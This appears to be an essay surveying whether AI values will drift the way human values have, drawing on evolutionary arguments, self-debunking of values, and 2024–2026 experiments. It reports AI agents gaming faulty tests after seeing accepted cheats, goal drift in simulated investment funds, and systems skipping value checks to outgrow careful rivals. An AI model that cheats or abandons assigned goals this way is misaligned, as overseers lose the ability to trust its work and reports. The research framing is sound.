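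Suppose 99% of AI systems belong to a careful group that checks whether each successor shares its values, and that this group grows by 50% a year. The other 1% skip the checks and grow by 60%. The careless group will be as large as the careful one after about 71 years, even though no system in the careful group has changed its values. Tomasik likewise notes that competing AI systems may be under pressure to improve themselves quickly, even if this makes them less likely to preserve their goals.

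Finnveden and colleagues describe a way AI systems' values might persist under competition. If AI systems are equally good at gaining resources whatever their final values are, a patient system can grow as fast as its rivals and spend the resources on its own goals later. Selection would then have little effect on values. This would work only if a system can check its successors' values without slowing down much. Otherwise, caring about those values is itself a disadvantage.

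Competition would not necessarily produce random values. Hanson told Grace that he could not imagine any evolutionary context favoring an AI system that wanted only paperclips, which he called a "cartoonish extreme". A commenter in the online discussion *When does competition lead to recognisable values* grants that selection and game theory explain many human drives, and that some other minds might develop similar ones. But the commenter suspects that calling the results "human values" is misleading. For example, agents that meet repeatedly might all learn to return favors without caring about someone who could never repay them.

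AI systems also face different selection pressures than human cultures did. Human cultures grew by conquering their neighbors, raising more children or attracting imitators. Companies select AI systems mainly for what customers will pay for and regulators will allow. This favors systems that behave well where people can see them but has little effect on values that nobody notices.

### AI systems that debunk their own values

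AI values might also change through argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments like Street's, which use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether we are justified in holding them. They give the example of someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

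An AI system could apply the same reasoning to itself. It would know that humans shaped its values, that evolution shaped humans, and that humans often influence others' values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this to people who come to distrust the goals their parents or religion trained them to pursue. Even if the argument is unsound, it would be dangerous if the system found it convincing.

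An AI system with no family, property or old habits to protect might follow an argument much further than most people would. If Hanson is right that arguments have seldom changed human values much, this may be another important difference from human history.

Dale and Saad don't think developers can solve this by hiding such arguments. A capable system would probably find them online or work them out, and might conclude that its developers had hidden the arguments because they were good. Training a system to accept only some of them is also risky. For example, a system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

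They therefore think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little than too much, as long as human overseers can correct them. A safe system could become dangerous by accepting a bad argument for changing its values, whereas accepting a good one would not make a dangerous system safe. This caution is sensible while nobody knows how to judge such arguments reliably. But a system built on the same principle in 1750 might have kept defending slavery until its overseers changed their minds.

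Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that could act only when most or all members agreed. If a bad argument had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three members, it would persuade all three once in 1,000 times. But the three members in their example are versions of the same language model, each with further training in a different philosophy. They might share a weakness from their original training, and an argument that exploited it could persuade all three.

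### How the comparison could fail

Each difference between humans and AI systems could make AI values either less stable or more stable than human values have been.

| Feature | Why AI values might change more | Why AI values might change less |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited biology | No common human brain pulls them back | Developers can train every system to the same standard |
| Dependence on others | A self-sufficient system needs nobody's cooperation | People can refuse to use or release a strange system |
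| Slow generations | A new system can replace an old one within months | A system need never die |
| Imperfect copying | One error can spread to every copy | Copies can preserve the original values exactly |
| Selection between groups | Systems that skip safety checks may grow faster | A dominant institution could end competition |

Human history therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how much AI values will change. Both columns could also be right at different times. Tomasik thinks values may drift a great deal before anyone learns to preserve them, so the values that become permanent could be almost completely alien to us. Nothing in the human past is quite like that. Slavery lasted thousands of years, but slaveholders died, their states fell, and later generations could end it.

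Even if AI systems resembled humans in all five respects, that would only give us more reason to expect large changes in their values. Whether those changes would be acceptable is a separate question, as Carlsmith's discussion of the Greeks shows. Foragers who lost their land to farmers would not have felt better knowing that earlier peoples had lost theirs too.

People can reject some outcomes without agreeing on everything they value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a large majority of people alive today would choose for life on Earth to survive, whatever else they disagreed about. Hanson finds such judgments very hard to make, but he has a limit too. When Mowshowitz asked him how bad the future would have to be before he wished that nobody had built AI, Hanson said it would have to be worse than humanity surviving for some number of years and then going extinct. He also said he would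 be disappointed if AI systems filled the universe with "vast uniformity".

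## What has been observed in AI systems so far

Researchers have started to test how AI values form and change, mostly in language models. A model's conduct can change when its developers train it further, which alters its parameters and can have lasting effects, more like an upbringing. It can also change when the model reads something new during a task, which is more like falling in with different company. Reading leaves the parameters alone and usually affects only that task. Most of the experiments below study what happens without further training.

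### Whether larger models have more settled values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then tried to place each model's outcomes on a single scale. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

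P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a gap of 0 into 50% and a gap of 1 into 84%. The scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also rarely went in circles by preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The largest did so in under 1% of cases, while random choices would do so in 25%. This looks a little like a young person's scattered opinions settling into a consistent outlook, although the researchers compared models of different sizes and did not watch one model grow up.

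In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave models a harder test. If a model prefers a good outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an even better version of that outcome to the same alternative. They made seven versions of each of 100 of the statements, from weakest to strongest, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose a statement as the statement improved. The average pass rate was only 59.5%, and the best model reached 80.1%. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model outperformed the largest.

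The test is strict because a model has to get through six steps without a dip. An 8% chance of a dip at each step would lower the pass rate to about 60%, and people would probably fail some of these comparisons too. So I think the result is evidence of rough preferences rather than no preferences.

Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering made them more consistent, and raised the smallest model's pass rate from 25% to 58%. This is a little like a person's values becoming more consistent through reflection. But reasoning helped the largest model much more with questions about life and species (56% to 90%) than with questions about religion (7% to 10%).

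A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven models' choices were consistent enough to predict 94.4% of their other choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

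This counts against treating the rankings as strong motives. However, a conscientious human translator also wouldn't do worse work because the client's money was going to her second-favorite charity. Some outcomes did affect the models, which did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

People also state values that they don't act on. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models and 47 people reported with the choices they made in realistic dilemmas. The correlation was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

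### Why models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models ranked outcomes more similarly. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair of models across 3,000 dilemmas. If we treat models like the societies in Galton's problem, ten models with an average correlation of 0.99 provide about as much information as one.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the agreement to the training that makes models safe and helpful. In either case, the models did not reach their values independently, so their agreement is poor evidence that any intelligent mind would reach the same values, or that those values are correct.

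It is less clear how close the models are to people. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models differed more from the country most similar to them than any two countries differed from each other. *Knowing But Not Doing*, by contrast, reports a correlation of 0.99 between models' and people's choices in the dilemmas. These findings are compatible because correlation does not depend on overall levels. A model that cared twice as much as people do about everything would still correlate perfectly with them.

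Zhang and colleagues also report that many models' answers varied less than those of any national population. Asking one model thousands of times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying a country, so the low variation is not very surprising. The close clustering of different models is better evidence that AI values are narrow.

Developers can also change these values on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to have the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside its training. Larger models gave low rankings to futures in which their preferences had reversed, but the researchers do not take this as evidence that current models resist retraining. States and missionaries have also tried to change people's values, but much more slowly and with less control. A trend from one generation of models to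 the next may therefore mainly reflect what companies wanted.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

"Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to move away from a goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In some runs, the agent's goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while it faced pressure from news articles and emails to care about profit. Other runs reversed the two goals. All four models drifted to some degree, but the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the task.

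*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When these models took over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a related test, some models bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the wrong old ones. A new official can pick up an office's bad habits in much the same way, and people pass on a good deal of human culture like this.

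Goal drift isn't always bad. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to prioritize insured patients in an emergency room, while the agents were under pressure from reports of deaths to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would have counted as drifting, though most people would probably approve. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no standard way to tell goal drift from acceptable adaptation. Historians face a similar problem in separating changed values from sensible responses to new conditions.

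An agent may also fail to pursue a goal even though its values haven't changed. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between an agent whose working text no longer contains the goal and one that still has the goal but loses track of what it applies to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how agents on long tasks compress earlier text to save space, which can silently delete a safety rule that hasn't come up for a while. Oral traditions can lose a rule in the same way, without anyone deciding to reject it.

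A model's manner can change as well as its goals. *ContextEcho* (2026) stopped 57 long coding sessions at various points and asked models about things like their identity and preferences. Even leading models sometimes departed from their usual manner as assistants, much as people take on the manner of their workplace.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In 54 runs, the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run that reached 101 versions. This persistence is informative because 100 steps were enough in the earlier random-walk example to distinguish values with a pull (a spread of 0.16) from values without one (0.50).

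The models' parameters stayed the same, so the same model wrote every version of a prompt. The study also measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. It would be a much better guide to long-run value drift if each model had trained its successor.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents copy one another's misconduct. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. In the main experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

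The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which was included in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
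| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid compares this to people who break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. The agents' values (V) may also have stayed the same while their beliefs (B) about what the rule allowed changed. When lone agents read that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. The teammate's work also showed agents how to cheat, which would help explain why many copied even cheats that had been rejected.

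The effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So the habit seems to have depended mostly on the conversation, not on a lasting change in the model.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying the planted cheater cannot explain all of the cheating, because its six neighbors made up about 3% of the agents that could choose whether to cheat. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating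 from 0% to 14%.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

A model's choices can also depend on what it has read about the past conduct of the person it is playing. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked models to act as a person deciding, for example, whether to return all, half or none of a €30 credit received by mistake. The models first read about something good, neutral or bad that the person had done in an unrelated situation. This history systematically changed the probability of each choice. After doing something good or bad, people can behave the same way again, feel they have earned some selfishness, or try to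 make up for a wrong. But a model playing a character may just be predicting what such a person would do.

The researchers also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponded to the person's moral history. Strengthening or reversing this pattern shifted the models' choices in either direction, and did so more than the written history had. This is a more direct way to change choices than any used in ordinary human persuasion.

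A group of agents can also end up with the wrong mix of values even if few of its members change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people particular values and let them talk to one another. By a strict measure, only 1.9% to 6.4% of them drifted, depending on the model. But many who were supposed to balance survival and self-expression came across as more concerned with survival. The study used each character's first two conversations as the baseline for drift, so it did not count errors already present by then. The problem seems to be that the models portrayed the assigned values wrongly from the start and stayed consistent, rather than changing their values over time as a society might.

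### How people and models reinforce each other's opinions

Models learn from people and also influence them. For example, Yakura and colleagues found that talking to a model trained on old texts lowered people's opinion of the past. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what might happen when people and models influence each other.

In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate a number. The AI system gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁ relative to its own evidence, and each person gives the AI system's answer a weight of λ₂. Everyone eventually finds the right number if

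(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, the group becomes confident in a wrong belief. This happens because people count their own opinions twice. Someone tells the AI system what she thinks, its next answer partly reflects her opinion, and she takes that answer as independent support. A village rumor can work the same way when several neighbors seem to confirm a story they all heard from one person.

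With 100 people, weights of 0.1 each reach the threshold. With a million, weights of 0.001 would be enough, though the researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model assumes there is a right answer, which may not be true of every moral question, but double counting could make people overconfident whether or not there is one.

The researchers also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that learned from them. Opinions on one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, began in two camps and had nearly all converged after 200 rounds. But language models played both the people and the authority, and models may agree more readily than people do.

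The evidence from real users is weaker. The variety of concepts in users' messages sometimes fell suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased over time. A new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. And people who write about fewer things have not necessarily come to share values.

### From thirty steps to several centuries

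These experiments are too short to be much evidence about the distant future. Menon and colleagues ran each investment test ten times for 30 steps. An agent with a 1% chance of abandoning its goal at each step would get through all ten runs without a failure about 5% of the time, so a perfect record would not quite rule out that failure rate. But the same agent would have only about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 steps.

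The rates of drift won't stay fixed either. All the models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted, but less than a year later Menon and colleagues found newer models that barely drifted in a similar test. Language models capable of such tasks are only a few years old, and companies keep retraining and replacing them. Forecasts that values will change fifty times faster, or last for millions of years, depend on assumptions about the economy and future engineering that none of these experiments tested.

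### ProgressGym and nine centuries of text

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used texts from 1221 to 2022 to train two models, one smaller and one larger, for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models stood in for the people of their time. The project compared the models' values using a questionnaire of 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions.

They then set three challenges for methods of training an AI system. The first was to keep up with human values as they changed from century to century. The second was to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the AI system's answers also influenced the simulated people, and the method scored well if their values still moved towards those of later centuries.

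Simply retraining the AI system on each new century's preferences scored best in the first two challenges. Methods that extended past trends into the future did slightly better only in the third (39.0 against 38.6). The researchers call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. The data covered only nine centuries, which left little to learn a trend from.

The simulated people were also a poor substitute for real ones. The models had learned from modern text first, and the researchers admit that the results reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all of the text was in English. The second and third challenges also rewarded closeness to later values, whatever those values were, so a version covering the change from foraging to farming would have counted growing acceptance of kings and slavery as progress.

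The project has not yet led to a proven method of predicting moral change. Its leader, Tianyi Qiu, later studied how people and AI systems might reinforce each other's opinions, in the 2025 work on lock-in. Researchers could now repeat the ProgressGym challenges with models trained only on old texts, but they would still need a separate argument that later values are better.
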